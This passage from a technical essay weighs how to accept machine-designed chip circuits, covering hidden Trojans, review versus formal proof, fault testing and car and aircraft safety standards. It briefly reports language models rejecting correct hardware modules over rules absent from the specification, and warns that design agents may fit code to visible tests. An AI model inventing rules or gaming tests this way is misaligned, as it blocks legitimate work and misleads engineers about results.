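Breaking a rule in this group is acceptable only if something else provides the protection and an analysis covers the effect. For example, *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026) presents adders that tolerate metastability, because no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect it. If an input is hovering between 5 and 6 and the adder adds 3, it is meant to output 8 or 9 instead of an arbitrary number. The adders are designed on the assumption that metastability spreads in the worst possible way. A machine-designed circuit with an analysis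 like that could reasonably go without a synchroniser. Passing a set of tests would not be enough, since Thompson's clockless circuit passed its tests but malfunctioned when the room temperature changed.

### Rules that keep a design easy to repair

Engineers often give each state of a circuit its own named signal. Kantrowitz and Noack, in *I'm Done Simulating; Now What?*, show how this helped on the Alpha 21164, a processor from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Each block of data in its cache had a state, such as valid or shared, and the team counted how often each command reached a block in each state. One count that should have been zero was 4, because a command to mark a block as shared had reached blocks that were already shared. The team investigated and found a design bug.

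A search might save a few gates by merging those state signals with the logic around them. The new circuit could be provably equivalent to the old one, but none of its signals would mean "shared", so the team could no longer make that table.

Changing the circuit would also be harder. Bentley reports in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* that about 9% of the design bugs studied came from changes, usually made to fix another bug or a timing problem, where the designer had missed some of the places the change affected. Designers would probably miss more of these places in a circuit whose parts have no clear roles.

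A circuit's tangled structure matters much less if nobody will edit the circuit by hand. When PrefixRL designs an adder, the RTL can still be written as a + b, and engineers can change that line and generate a new adder. If the RTL itself were rewritten in an equally tangled form, they would have nothing simple to edit.

Rules that make chips easier to test can also conflict with other goals. Designers normally connect registers into a scan chain, extra wiring that lets a tester load and read them. *Eleven Ways to Boost Your Synchronizer* (Beer and Ginosar, 2014) advises leaving scan and reset out of synchronisers because the extra circuitry can slow settling. An engineer who understands both rules can justify breaking the less important one.

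### Rules that expose hidden logic

*When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) describes security bugs that researchers planted in PULPissimo, an open-source chip. One bug made the debug unit check only 31 of the 32 bits of its password, so it accepted two passwords instead of one. A random wrong password would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being the extra one.

The usual circuit for this job compares all 32 pairs of bits in the same way and combines the results. A missing comparison should be easy to see in that regular pattern, whereas in a heavily optimised circuit it might look like another optimisation. But a regular structure doesn't guarantee that reviewers will notice the error, and none of the 54 teams that searched the chip in a competition found this bug.

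Someone could also deliberately hide a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that stays inactive until a rare event triggers it. An equivalence check will expose the Trojan if the reference is clean and the comparison covers every case, but engineers often exclude cases that should never happen. For example, a controller with five states needs three bits, which leaves three unused patterns. If one of those patterns unlocks the debug port and the checker ignores unused patterns, the check will miss the Trojan. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) addresses Trojans of this kind.

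An adder with no memory can have an unusual structure once a proof has covered every input, because it has no unused states that could hide a fault. A controller needs more caution, especially if it handles passwords, keys or access rights. The team should define what the controller does in every unused state and include those states in the proof. If a machine wrote the whole block and no trusted reference exists, readable code is one of the few protections left.

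### The case for judging by results

Supporters of metric-based acceptance can point out that proofs cover far more cases than a person can. Intel used formal proofs to find over 100 bugs in the Pentium 4 before production, and Bentley believes that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check at that stage. One affected multiplication for roughly 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ random pairs of inputs. It could easily have reached customers, as the earlier Pentium's division flaw did, and a reviewer is unlikely to spot such a bug from the circuit's general structure.

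Review can also reject good designs. Figures for human chip reviewers are scarce, but Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured how often language models make this mistake. He gave 12 models a specification and one module at a time, drawn from 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules. The models rejected correct modules 24% of the time (325 rejections) and accepted faulty ones 4% of the time (59 acceptances). Some rejections cited rules about reset style, delay or coding convention that weren't in the specification.

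The models varied widely in how often they rejected correct modules. The best rejected fewer than 2% of them, and the worst rejected 59%. The result also doesn't show that people reject good circuits as often as the models did. Three of the weaker models did much better when they had to trace the logic and give their reasons before their verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Doing the same might help human reviewers, though Mahmud didn't test it on them.

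Conventional designs also fail, and the Siemens survey found a low rate of first-silicon success. Intel recorded 7,855 logic bugs in the Pentium 4 before tape-out, and about 13% of those it analysed were slips such as typos and careless copying. These figures are evidence against assuming that a human design is safe, but they don't show that machine-made designs fail less often.

*ARES* (2026), which uses language models to improve RTL, is an example of metric-based acceptance. It verifies each rewrite against the original design, runs it through commercial synthesis, and keeps it only if the combined score improves, regardless of whether an engineer would recognise the result.

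### The case for judging by familiarity

Metrics and proofs cover only what someone thought to specify. In the PULPissimo experiment, the researchers tried to find 31 bugs with formal tools. Although they already knew where the bugs were, they could write suitable properties for only 17 of them, and the tools detected 15. The 54 competing teams didn't know the bugs in advance and relied on reading the code and simulating it. According to the researchers' table, at least one team found 19.

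The teams and the formal tools found quite different bugs. Of the 31 bugs, both found 8, only the formal tools found 7, only the teams found 11, and both missed 5. Using both approaches would have caught 26. One of the missed bugs was an encryption key stored in unprotected memory. The firmware chose the address, so the hardware code alone didn't reveal the problem. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) lists such interactions between hardware and software among four known limits of automated verification, along with faults that span several modules.

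The teams' total may be too high. The researchers introduced two bugs by replacing a security setting called PULP_SECURE with PULP_SEC, which was always on. Their table credits the teams with finding both, but one passage says no team found them, which would reduce the total to 17. Either way, a single reviewer would find fewer bugs than the best of 54 teams.

Other records suggest that inspection is valuable but can't replace automated checks. Code inspection found 1,554 of the Pentium 4's bugs, about 20% of the total and many more than formal proof did. On the Alpha 21164, manual inspection of simulation results found only 7% of the bugs, while automatic checks built around the design's rules found 34%. Reading simulation results differs from reading code, and these percentages leave out the bugs that nobody found. Both teams were also inspecting human designs, and inspection may work less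 well on a circuit with no recognisable plan.

A search can also exploit gaps in the tests. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns that an agent with full access to test results may fit its code to those tests instead of the intended behaviour. It suggests keeping the feedback used for repairs separate from the final scoring. Getting several models to agree isn't a reliable substitute for good tests. In *NoTB* (2026), when four designs agreed in simulation, the share that were correct ranged from 43% to 84% depending on which language model had written the tests.

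Another argument for convention is that it draws on experience of past failures, which engineers have sometimes written down. *VLSI CPU Bugs* (Supnik, 1991), an internal DEC memo, lists the bugs found in four generations of processors. In one bug, the chip checked all 32 bits of a value when it should have checked only the lowest three. A reviewer who has read such a list has specific faults to look for in a new design.

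Inherited habits can lose their value. The Pentium 4 team eventually ran tests handed down from earlier processors and found no significant problems. Knowledge of earlier failures was more useful for deciding where to focus. Intel concentrated its proofs on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding because bugs in those areas had reached customers before.

The Pentium 4 also suggests that an unfamiliar design can be repaired quickly. It borrowed almost nothing from earlier implementations, and 350% more bugs were filed before tape-out than for the Pentium Pro. Yet it went from tape-out to production approval in ten months, an Intel record for a new design of its type. Its engineers had spent years learning the design, though, and there may be nobody who knows a machine-made block that well.

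The case for judging a design by its results is much stronger for a small arithmetic circuit with a complete specification. A familiar design is more useful when the circuit uses several clocks, handles secrets, or has behaviour that nobody has fully specified.

### Choosing readable code at Google

Google looked for both good results and readability when it used AlphaEvolve to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. AlphaEvolve produced a short formula. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processing capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is:

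score = −(c + m + m ÷ c + c ÷ m)

The scheduler assigns the job to a machine with a high score, though other objectives also affect the choice. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a score of −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has shares of 0.5 and 0.1, which gives −5.8. The first machine scores higher because the job would use its processors and memory in equal proportion, so neither is likely to run out while the other is idle.

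An engineer can work that out from the formula alone. Any reader can also see that the formula divides by both shares, so a job that needed no memory would require special handling. The same weakness could be much harder to find in a neural network.

Novikov and colleagues say Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Since the more readable option also performed better, we can't infer from Google's choice how much performance it would have given up for readability. The possible damage was also limited, because the formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found capable of running the job.

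Novikov and colleagues argue that AlphaEvolve's circuit proposals foster trust because they are written in Verilog, which hardware engineers already use. A familiar language helps engineers inspect a change, but Verilog can still describe a circuit that nobody understands, so a reviewer should judge whether the particular code is clear.

### Turning expert layouts into a score

Another way to combine the two approaches is to train a program to score how closely a design resembles expert work. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, a paper from Nanjing University and Huawei, uses this method because its researchers found habits such as avoiding notches hard to express in a formula.

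The method starts with a finished expert layout and treats it as if the expert had placed the macros one at a time. At each step, it compares the expert's position for the next macro with a random legal position. A neural network learns to give the expert's position a higher reward. The greater the difference between the two rewards, the higher the probability the network assigns to the expert's position being the better one. A difference of 2, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88%.

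A second version looks for rewards that make the expert's whole sequence of moves score better than the sequences its own placement program would choose, without using these pairs. In both versions, the placement program then trains on the learned rewards and gets one after every macro, whereas AlphaChip gets a reward only at the end.

The researchers trained each version on 50 expert-assisted layouts of a variant of Ariane, and separately on 50 such layouts of superblue1, a design from a 2015 contest. The table compares the resulting layouts with an expert's and with those of MaskPlace, a similar program whose rewards are based on wirelength.

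| Measurement | MaskPlace | Learned from pairs | Learned from sequences | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, routed wire (m) | 7.21 | 9.16 | 8.91 | 7.71 |
| Ariane, total negative slack (ns) | −3,760 | −3,147 | −3,067 | −2,767 |
| superblue1, routed wire (m) | 139.40 | 132.80 | 121.52 | 108.49 |
| superblue1, total negative slack (ns) | −315,000 | −153,000 | −172,000 | −129,000 |

Both learned rewards gave better total slack than the wirelength reward, but the expert's was the best. The order was different for worst slack on superblue1, where learning from pairs gave −59.2 nanoseconds, better than the expert's −66.5, and learning from sequences gave −78.0, slightly worse than MaskPlace's −77.4. On Ariane, MaskPlace used the least wire but had the worst total slack, so wirelength was a poor guide to timing there.

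The researchers then applied the rewards to seven other contest designs without retraining. Among five programs, the version that learned from sequences had the best average rank for total slack and the third best for worst slack. They didn't include expert layouts in that comparison, so they tested the claim of expert-level results only on the two training designs.

Matching an expert's choices also didn't guarantee a better layout. On superblue18, one of the new designs, the network that learned from pairs picked the expert's position only 9% of the time, no better than chance, while the other network picked it 38% of the time. Yet the first network's layout had better total slack, at −23,000 nanoseconds compared with −31,000 for the second. A conventional program beat both with −18,000. A learned score can guide the search towards sensible layouts, but a low score is a weak reason to reject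 a layout that measures well, because the score doesn't show whether a departure from expert habits is a mistake or an improvement.

### How much risk a saving can justify

A team still has to weigh the gain against the chance of an expensive mistake. The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose a new circuit would save $2 million, and an error that escaped into production would cost $100 million. The break-even point is:

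$2 million ÷ $100 million = 2%

The team should accept the circuit only if it raises the chance of such an error by less than 2 percentage points compared with whatever they would otherwise build. If the alternative is a circuit that has worked in earlier chips, nearly all the new circuit's risk is extra. If an engineer would have to design a replacement from scratch, that design would have risks too, so the team should count only the difference between the two.

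Suppose the team estimates the extra risk at 3 percentage points, 2 from possible logic errors and 1 from physical effects or a wrong specification. The expected loss is $3 million, so the team should reject the circuit. A proof that costs $200,000 might cut the risk of a logic error from 2 points to 0.1. The total extra risk would then be 1.1 points and the expected loss $1.1 million, which makes the circuit worth building. The proof does not reduce the other 1 point, so it would not justify building a circuit whose main danger was a missing synchroniser.

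The team could keep the old circuit on the chip as a fallback and let software switch to it. This would make an error less expensive but no less likely. Suppose the fallback costs $500,000 in extra area and testing, and reduces the cost of an error it can handle from $100 million to $10 million. If it works for 80% of errors, the average error costs $28 million (80% of $10 million plus 20% of $100 million).

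| Option | Saving after extra costs | Average cost of an error | Break-even extra risk | Estimated extra risk | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New circuit alone | $2.0m | $100m | 2.0 points | 3.0 points | −$1.0m |
| With a proof | $1.8m | $100m | 1.8 points | 1.1 points | +$0.7m |
| With a fallback | $1.5m | $28m | 5.4 points | 3.0 points | +$0.7m |

Keeping the old circuit as a fallback makes no sense if the new circuit's only benefit is a smaller area, because the old circuit would cancel the saving. A fallback suits circuits that save power or time. The Pentium 4 saved about 20 watts by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, a risky departure from a clock that always runs. Engineers could turn this feature off during validation, so they ran the same tests with it on and off and compared the results at every clock tick.

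A fallback also has to detect the error. *Metastability in Better Than Worst Case Designs* describes circuits that capture a signal twice, the second time slightly later, and restart from the later value if the two differ. Some proposed versions were wrong because their designers misunderstood what happens when a signal arrives late. The first register may become metastable, and then the comparison can't be trusted. A company also can't count on a software update to repair the chip. *When a Patch is Not Enough* explains that microcode patches can change how a processor carries out its instructions only in limited ways.

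The extra risk is the hardest number to estimate. A short record of success is weak evidence, as is a handful of working test chips. Even after 20 machine-designed circuits without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, so most teams need proofs and physical measurements to justify a low estimate.

The calculation also assumes that the company can afford a large loss. If it accepted 30 circuits, each with an independent 1% chance of a $100 million error, it would save $60 million and expect to lose about $30 million. But it would also have a 26% chance of at least one such error, which a small company might not survive.

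### A procedure for reviewing a rule-breaking design

1. **Record the change.** State which version the machine started from, which level of the design it changed, and what its evaluator rewarded. Measure the gain against the old circuit after running both through the same synthesis and layout.

2. **Write down each broken rule and its purposes.** Search the bug records of earlier chips if nobody remembers why the rule exists. If a search of a few days finds no reason, don't reject the design for breaking that rule.

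3. **Replace stand-in rules with measurements.** Waive the rule once the finished layout meets its targets for the quantity in question.

4. **Keep rules that cover unmodelled effects.** Waive one only if an engineer can name another protection and show, by analysis or measurements on silicon, that it works. Run a separate check on every signal that crosses between clocks.

5. **Test how easily people can repair the design.** Plant a fault and ask an engineer who didn't work on the circuit to find it, then to make a small change. Accept a slow result only if the team can regenerate the circuit from readable code or replace it whole.

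6. **Look for places to hide logic.** List every unused state and excluded input, and include them in the proof where possible. For circuits that protect secrets or control access, have an independent engineer read the code as well.

7. **Hold back some checks.** Use tests and properties that neither the search program nor the people running it have seen. If the design fails, replace those checks before testing a revised version.

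8. **Ask for reasons before verdicts.** Anyone who objects should describe the failure they expect, the conditions that would cause it, and a test that could reveal it. Run that test. If no available test could reveal the failure, treat the objection under step 4.

9. **Calculate the break-even point.** Use a low and a high estimate of the extra risk. If the decision changes between them, get a stronger proof, add a fallback or keep the old circuit.

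10. **Sign the decision and keep it with the design.** Record the waived rules, the assumptions behind each proof, and the person responsible for the circuit. Review it again before anyone changes its clocks, moves it to a new manufacturing process or reuses it in another chip.

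## Fault testing and safety standards for cars and aircraft

Proof and review can establish that a design is correct, but the factory can still make a faulty chip from it. A design error appears in every chip because every chip is made from the same masks. If the program that repairs PrefixRL's graphs left out a column, every copy of that adder would give the same wrong sums. A manufacturing defect, such as a broken wire or two wires that touch, normally affects a single chip, and the defects differ from one bad chip to the next.

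*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes two other kinds of fault that appear later. In early-life failure, some weak chips pass their tests but start to go wrong within weeks or months. Ageing slowly wears out even well-made chips, so designers leave margins of voltage and speed.

An equivalence proof covers only design errors. Manufacturers also test each chip for defects, and the electronics in a car or an aircraft have to detect faults while they run. A machine-designed circuit could make testing or fault detection harder even if it functions correctly.

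### Finding a stuck wire

Factory test equipment loads values into a chip's registers through the scan chain, lets the clock tick, and reads the results back. Software chooses the values in advance. It can't model every way a wire might break, so it usually assumes that a defect holds one wire permanently at 0 or 1, called a stuck-at fault. *A Comprehensive Test Pattern Generation Approach Exploiting SAT Attack for Logic Locking* (2022) describes a procedure in which the software assigns both faults to every line in the circuit, including the inputs and outputs, and looks for values that would expose each fault.

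The carry for one column of an adder is a small example. Its formula is (a AND b) OR ((a XOR b) AND c), where c is the incoming carry. If a designer builds the XOR from an OR, a NAND (which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1) and an AND that combines their outputs, the circuit has six gates. The table gives the correct output of each gate in three tests, each named after its values of a, b and c.

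| Gate | Test 001 | Test 101 | Test 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = a AND b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| O = a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N = a NAND b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P = O AND N | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H = P AND c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry = G OR H | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A test exposes a stuck wire only if its inputs would normally give the wire the opposite value and the difference reaches the carry. If P is stuck at 1, test 001 gives a carry of 1 instead of 0. If G is stuck at 0, test 111 gives 0 instead of 1. Each gate's output can be stuck at 0 or at 1, which makes 12 possible faults, and the three tests expose 11 of them.

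No test can expose the twelfth fault, N stuck at 1, because it turns the XOR into an OR, and as shown earlier, that change never affects the carry. Engineers call a gate like N redundant.

A chip with this fault still works, but the fault can hide another one. Suppose G is also stuck at 0. In test 111, P and H now become 1, so the carry is 1 and the chip passes. It also passes the other two tests. But when a and b are 1 and c is 0, the carry is 0 instead of 1, so the chip gets 1 + 1 wrong. *A Fast Heuristic Algorithm for Redundancy Removal* (2015) warns that undetectable faults can prevent tests from detecting other faults, so a set of tests that seems complete may not be.

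Deleting N and connecting O directly to H removes the redundancy and solves the problem. The only test that then catches G stuck at 0 is 110, the case the three tests missed. Alternatively, the designer could keep N and use the same XOR for the sum digit. The stuck N would then make that digit wrong when a and b are both 1, even though the carry is still right.

### Testing irregular circuits

An irregular circuit isn't necessarily harder to test. In an adder built directly from a legal prefix graph, each node joins two blocks that don't overlap. An engineer can therefore control whether the right-hand block sends a carry, independently of the left-hand block, and set the columns further left so that any difference reaches a sum digit. This can expose a stuck-at fault on any wire that the sum depends on. The same reasoning applies to both the irregular eight-bit adder and Sklansky's design.

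Synthesis can add redundancy afterwards. According to *A Fast Heuristic Algorithm for Redundancy Removal*, very few synthesis tools, if any, guarantee redundancy-free circuits. A search that rewards small area will tend to remove redundant gates, but one that rewards speed may add them. The carry-skip adder, a conventional design, has an extra path that lets a carry jump over several columns. If that path is stuck at 0, the carry still arrives by the ordinary route, so the sum is right but late. A test that ignores timing can't detect this fault, and the chip may fail at full speed.

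Tests for conventional arithmetic can catch every stuck-at fault on the list. *A Novel RTL ATPG Model Based on Gate Inherent Faults* (2016) reports 100% coverage for a 64-bit adder generated from a plus sign in the source code and for an eight-bit multiplier, after the removal of redundant logic. Roy and colleagues report gains in area and delay for PrefixRL's adders, but those measurements don't show how easy the adders are to test. A team that wants to use one in a car would also have to measure its testability.

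The measurement is fairly easy because finding a test is a form of equivalence checking. The software compares the correct circuit with a copy that has one stuck wire. Any input that makes them differ is a test, and a proof that they never differ means the fault is undetectable. The circuits are identical apart from the stuck wire, so this is usually easier than comparing two unrelated designs. A reviewer should run the same program on the old and new circuits and compare how many faults it proves undetectable and how many it leaves unresolved. The unresolved faults are more worrying because some of them could produce wrong answers.

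Even full coverage is weak evidence that the tests will catch real defects. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) calls the stuck-at model "grossly inaccurate". For one class of defect, it cites an estimate that over 90% of detections can't be explained by the 1s and 0s the fault models require, which means the tests found most of those chips by luck.

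Many defects only slow a signal down, or cause errors only at certain voltages and temperatures. A slightly slow wire matters more in a circuit like PrefixRL's, where many paths have almost no time to spare, but it is also easier to detect there, as long as the factory tests the chip at full clock speed.

### Processors that silently give wrong answers

Factory tests miss far more defective chips than the industry intends. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres prove defective during their lifetime after passing the manufacturer's tests, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million can give a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

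The silent-error rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms from several vendors, and newer platforms showed no clear improvement. Meta (2025) gives a similar overall rate of about one device in a thousand. It puts the historical rate of bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays at one fault per million devices.

Defective processors fail intermittently. In Google's tests, they produced wrong outputs at a median rate of about 820,000 per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 51 days. AI accelerators already known to be defective had a similar rate while running training jobs.

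These faults are hard to find before a machine goes into service. On one widely used Google server platform, tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, crash records and other warning signs revealed 49%, and checks in users' own software found the remaining 10%. Meta says that looking for suspicious patterns of software errors on particular cores outperforms its testing-based methods by 41%.

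Vavelidou and colleagues tried a different kind of test on more than 3,000 Google servers with suspected or confirmed defects. Their software repeats many of an ordinary program's instructions and compares the results. This can catch a fault even when both attempts run on the same broken hardware, as the researchers showed by simulating a stuck-at fault in a small RISC-V processor. The stuck signal indicated that a number was ready before it had arrived. The first of two identical multiplications therefore used 0 instead, while the second ran late enough to get the right number.

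On the real servers, these checks found 39% more defective machines than the programs' own checks of their final output. Of the 100 defective servers the researchers studied in detail, only one produced errors when they tested a single instruction by itself. The others produced errors only when they ran longer sequences of instructions, sometimes a whole program. A short factory test could easily miss faults like these.

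ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, found many of its defective graphics processors only after deploying them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 that had corrupted AI training or failed tests based on it. In the company's confirmed cases, only 25% of the faults appeared during testing before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of the defective processors.

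Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear, and the vendor's analysis points to changes in electrical resistance under heavy use. Google's researchers don't think ordinary ageing explains the early failures they saw, because the chips fail long before the end of their expected life. A year is early for a chip to wear out, so the two companies may be describing similar faults under different names. ByteDance's sample is too small to tell.

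None of these studies attributes the problem to machine-made design. Google's engineers became aware of it in 2016 or 2017, before PrefixRL or AlphaEvolve existed. An ordinary logic error would affect every chip of the same design, but this problem affects one in a thousand. Google leaves known design bugs out of its estimate, although it acknowledges that a few of the chips it returned to vendors may have had them. The studies don't compare machine-made circuits with human-designed ones, so they can't rule out that machine-made design has a small effect on how many defects escape testing.

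Such an effect would matter most in arithmetic circuits, the kind that PrefixRL and AlphaEvolve have redesigned. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) explains that caches usually have error-correcting codes, while adders and multipliers often have no protection because it would slow them down. A fault in a processor's control logic will probably crash the program, but a fault in its floating-point arithmetic is more likely to produce a wrong number that nobody notices.

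*Veritas* simulated stuck-at faults in individual gates of arithmetic units, using models of five processors, and ran programs to the end to see which faults corrupted the output. A chip company could use the same method to compare a machine-designed adder with the one it replaces. The stuck-at model would probably exaggerate the error rates, since many real defects cause errors only some of the time, but that should matter less in a comparison between two circuits.

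Companies can also repeat scan tests after a chip leaves the factory. In one design that Mitra and colleagues describe, this adds about 1% to the chip's area and power use and reduces performance by about 3%. Amazon, Intel and Nvidia have built versions of the idea. The tests could catch faults that develop with age, but they would still miss the redundant N gate, because no input exposes it.

Carmakers expect much lower defect rates than data centres do. Manufacturers aim for about 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips and close to zero in automotive ones, according to SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. The data-centre rates therefore can't be applied directly to cars, but they show that a chip can pass its factory test and still be faulty, a risk the rest of the system has to handle.

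### How ISO 26262 rates a design tool

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in cars. It covers design software as well as the finished chip, since faulty software could put an error into a design or fail to find one. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes the two scales a team uses to rate each tool. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that the tool could not introduce or miss an error that affects safety, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence of preventing or catching the tool's errors, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise.

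The two ratings together give the tool confidence level, or TCL:

| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no further approval, but for TCL2 or TCL3 the team must qualify the tool by giving evidence that it is reliable. The rating applies to a tool in a particular use, so the same program can be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another. Siemens notes that many uses of chip-design software rate TI2, so the TCL usually depends on how well the tool's errors are detected.

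Suppose a company uses a generator like PrefixRL to design 32-bit adders for a brake controller. A wrong sum could affect braking, so the generator is TI2. After the last change to each adder's gates, the company proves that the adder matches a + b for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs. A wrong adder is then very unlikely to go undetected, which supports a rating of TD1. The generator is therefore TCL1 and needs no qualification, even if nobody can explain why its neural network chose a particular arrangement of gates.

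The company also has to rate the equivalence checker. The checker can't put an error into the adder, but it could miss one, so it is also TI2. If a second checker from another vendor repeats the proof, the company can argue for TD1. Verifying the recorded proof steps with a separate program would also help, but it wouldn't reveal that the first checker had misread the circuit file. Without a second check, the company would probably have to qualify the equivalence checker.

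Suppose a language model produces the 22-bit accumulator described earlier, and the company tests it only by simulation. Random tests would almost certainly miss the one case in which it fails, so the company has no good argument for even medium confidence that its tests would catch an error. The tool is TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3. If the company also tested extreme values and planted faults to measure how many its tests catch, it might justify TD2 and bring the tool to TCL2, but it would still have to qualify the tool.

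ISO 26262 allows four ways to qualify a tool: experience of using it, an evaluation of how its maker developed it, testing of the tool itself, or evidence that its maker followed a safety standard. None suits a language model well. Experience with one version is weak evidence about the next, and good results on sample circuits don't guarantee a good result on a new one. Proving the accumulator correct would probably take less work than qualifying the model.

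Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* calls it a common misconception that a tool must reach TCL1 to be usable, because ISO 26262 allows tools at TCL2 and TCL3 once the team has qualified them. The tool's level still matters a great deal for a learned generator, since checking one circuit is much easier than showing that the generator will always be right.

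### Independent assessment for aircraft

DO-254 is the corresponding guidance for airborne electronics. It assigns hardware a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Under DO-254, a team that independently checks a tool's output does not have to qualify the tool.

Siemens (2023) explains that independent assessment under DO-254 means confirming a tool's output by a method separate from the tool. A team can also cite relevant history, which is evidence that the tool has given acceptable results before. If the team has neither, the requirements depend on the assurance level. Semiconductor Engineering's *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs* describes a procedure in which a design tool needs basic qualification at level C and more demanding qualification at levels A and B, while a verification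 tool needs only basic qualification at levels A and B.

An equivalence check by unrelated software could serve as the independent assessment of the machine-designed adder. The simulation of the accumulator would be much less convincing, especially if the language model that removed the bit also wrote the tests.

An aircraft company would find it hard to claim relevant history for a new circuit generator. Nvidia's Hopper processors contain AI-designed circuits, but the aircraft company would probably use a different version of the software, with different standard cells and circuits.

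Siemens says that teams designing airborne hardware have sometimes claimed independent assessment or relevant history without enough evidence. European regulators responded in 2020 with AMC 20-152A, which added objectives to DO-254, and the US regulator issued its counterpart in 2022. Siemens sells tools for this kind of checking, so it benefits from stricter rules, but its complaint is reasonable because an assessment that covers only part of the output gives little reason to trust the rest.

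Under both standards, trust in a design therefore depends mostly on the checker rather than the generator. Conventional tools need checking too. *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022) reports that logic-synthesis programs are prone to design and implementation errors, and that developers often test them only on fixed sets of sample circuits. The standards differ mainly in what counts as a check. Under ISO 26262, it can be anything in the design process that would prevent or catch a tool's error, while DO-254's independent assessment is of the tool's output itself.

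### How far one fault spreads

A safety team also needs to know what a circuit does when part of it breaks. Two circuits with the same function can fail very differently, and an equivalence proof won't show this because it compares them only when they are working.

Many chips detect errors with a parity check. A separate circuit predicts from the inputs whether the answer should contain an even or odd number of 1s, and raises an alarm if the answer doesn't match. The check always detects a single wrong digit but not two, because two errors cancel out.

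The eight-bit adders described earlier give 68 for 45 + 23. Suppose the carry signal from block 2:0, which covers the three lowest columns, is stuck at 0:

| Adder | Faulty answer | Wrong digits | Parity alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 60 | 4 | No |
| Ripple | 60 | 4 | No |
| Kogge-Stone | 76 | 1 | Yes |

In the irregular adder, block 2:0 feeds the next three carries, and one of those feeds the carry after it, so a single fault changes four binary digits. Kogge-Stone calculates most of the later carries through other blocks. The familiar ripple adder limits the fault's spread no better than the irregular one, so a recognised structure doesn't guarantee that faults stay contained. Kogge-Stone can also fail without raising an alarm. With the same fault, it gives 12 instead of 132 for 45 + 87, because two binary digits are wrong.

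Designers can make parity checking reliable by keeping the logic for each output digit separate, so that one fault changes only one digit. This can add nearly as much circuitry as a second copy of the circuit. Mitra and colleagues point out that if designers allow some sharing, one fault is no longer guaranteed to change only one digit, and the extra area and energy can still exceed 20%. A search that rewards small area will share logic wherever it can. This could save a few gates but weaken error detection, even though the circuit would still give the same outputs when it has no fault.

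The team can measure the effect by simulating each possible stuck-at fault while the circuit runs realistic work. It should count how many faults change the output and how many of those set off an alarm, then repeat the test on the old circuit. For aircraft, the team also needs to simulate brief bit flips from radiation. The FAA's *AC 20-152A* (2022), the US circular on airborne electronics, does not cover them.

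### Copies that fail together

Safety-critical chips often contain two copies of a circuit and a comparator that raises an alarm if their outputs differ. When both copies work, the comparator's output never changes, so an optimiser could delete the second copy and fix the alarm at 0. The optimised design would pass an equivalence check because it behaves identically to the original until something breaks.

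Conventional tools can make this mistake too. *A Fast Heuristic Algorithm for Redundancy Removal* describes an algorithm meant to find two kinds of redundancy, one of which is functional duplication. Removing duplicates is useful in an ordinary chip but defeats the purpose of a safety mechanism that relies on them. Designers therefore have to mark the second copy as protected. A team using machine search should confirm that both copies are still in the final netlist, then simulate a fault in each and check that the alarm works.

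Two intact copies can still fail together if they share a power supply, a clock or a design error. Suppose each copy fails once in a million hours on average. If the failures were independent, the chance of both copies failing in the same hour would be one in a trillion. But if 1% of failures affected both copies, the chance would be about one in 100 million, or 10,000 times higher. That alone would reach the limit of ISO 26262's usual target for the most safety-critical functions, which is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

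A layout search that rewards short wires may place redundant copies of a circuit side by side or mix their cells, which increases the risk that one hot spot or voltage drop affects both. Human designers usually keep the copies apart, which uses more wire but makes a shared fault less likely. A team should make this separation a fixed rule in the search, because a score based on wirelength and timing would penalise it.

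Machine search might also help here, because it can produce many correct adders with different structures. If one copy were irregular and the other were a Kogge-Stone adder, a voltage drop would be less likely to cause the same wrong answer in both. Different structures wouldn't protect against a mistake in the shared specification, and the team would still have to measure how often the two copies failed together.

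### Using a machine-made circuit in a certified chip

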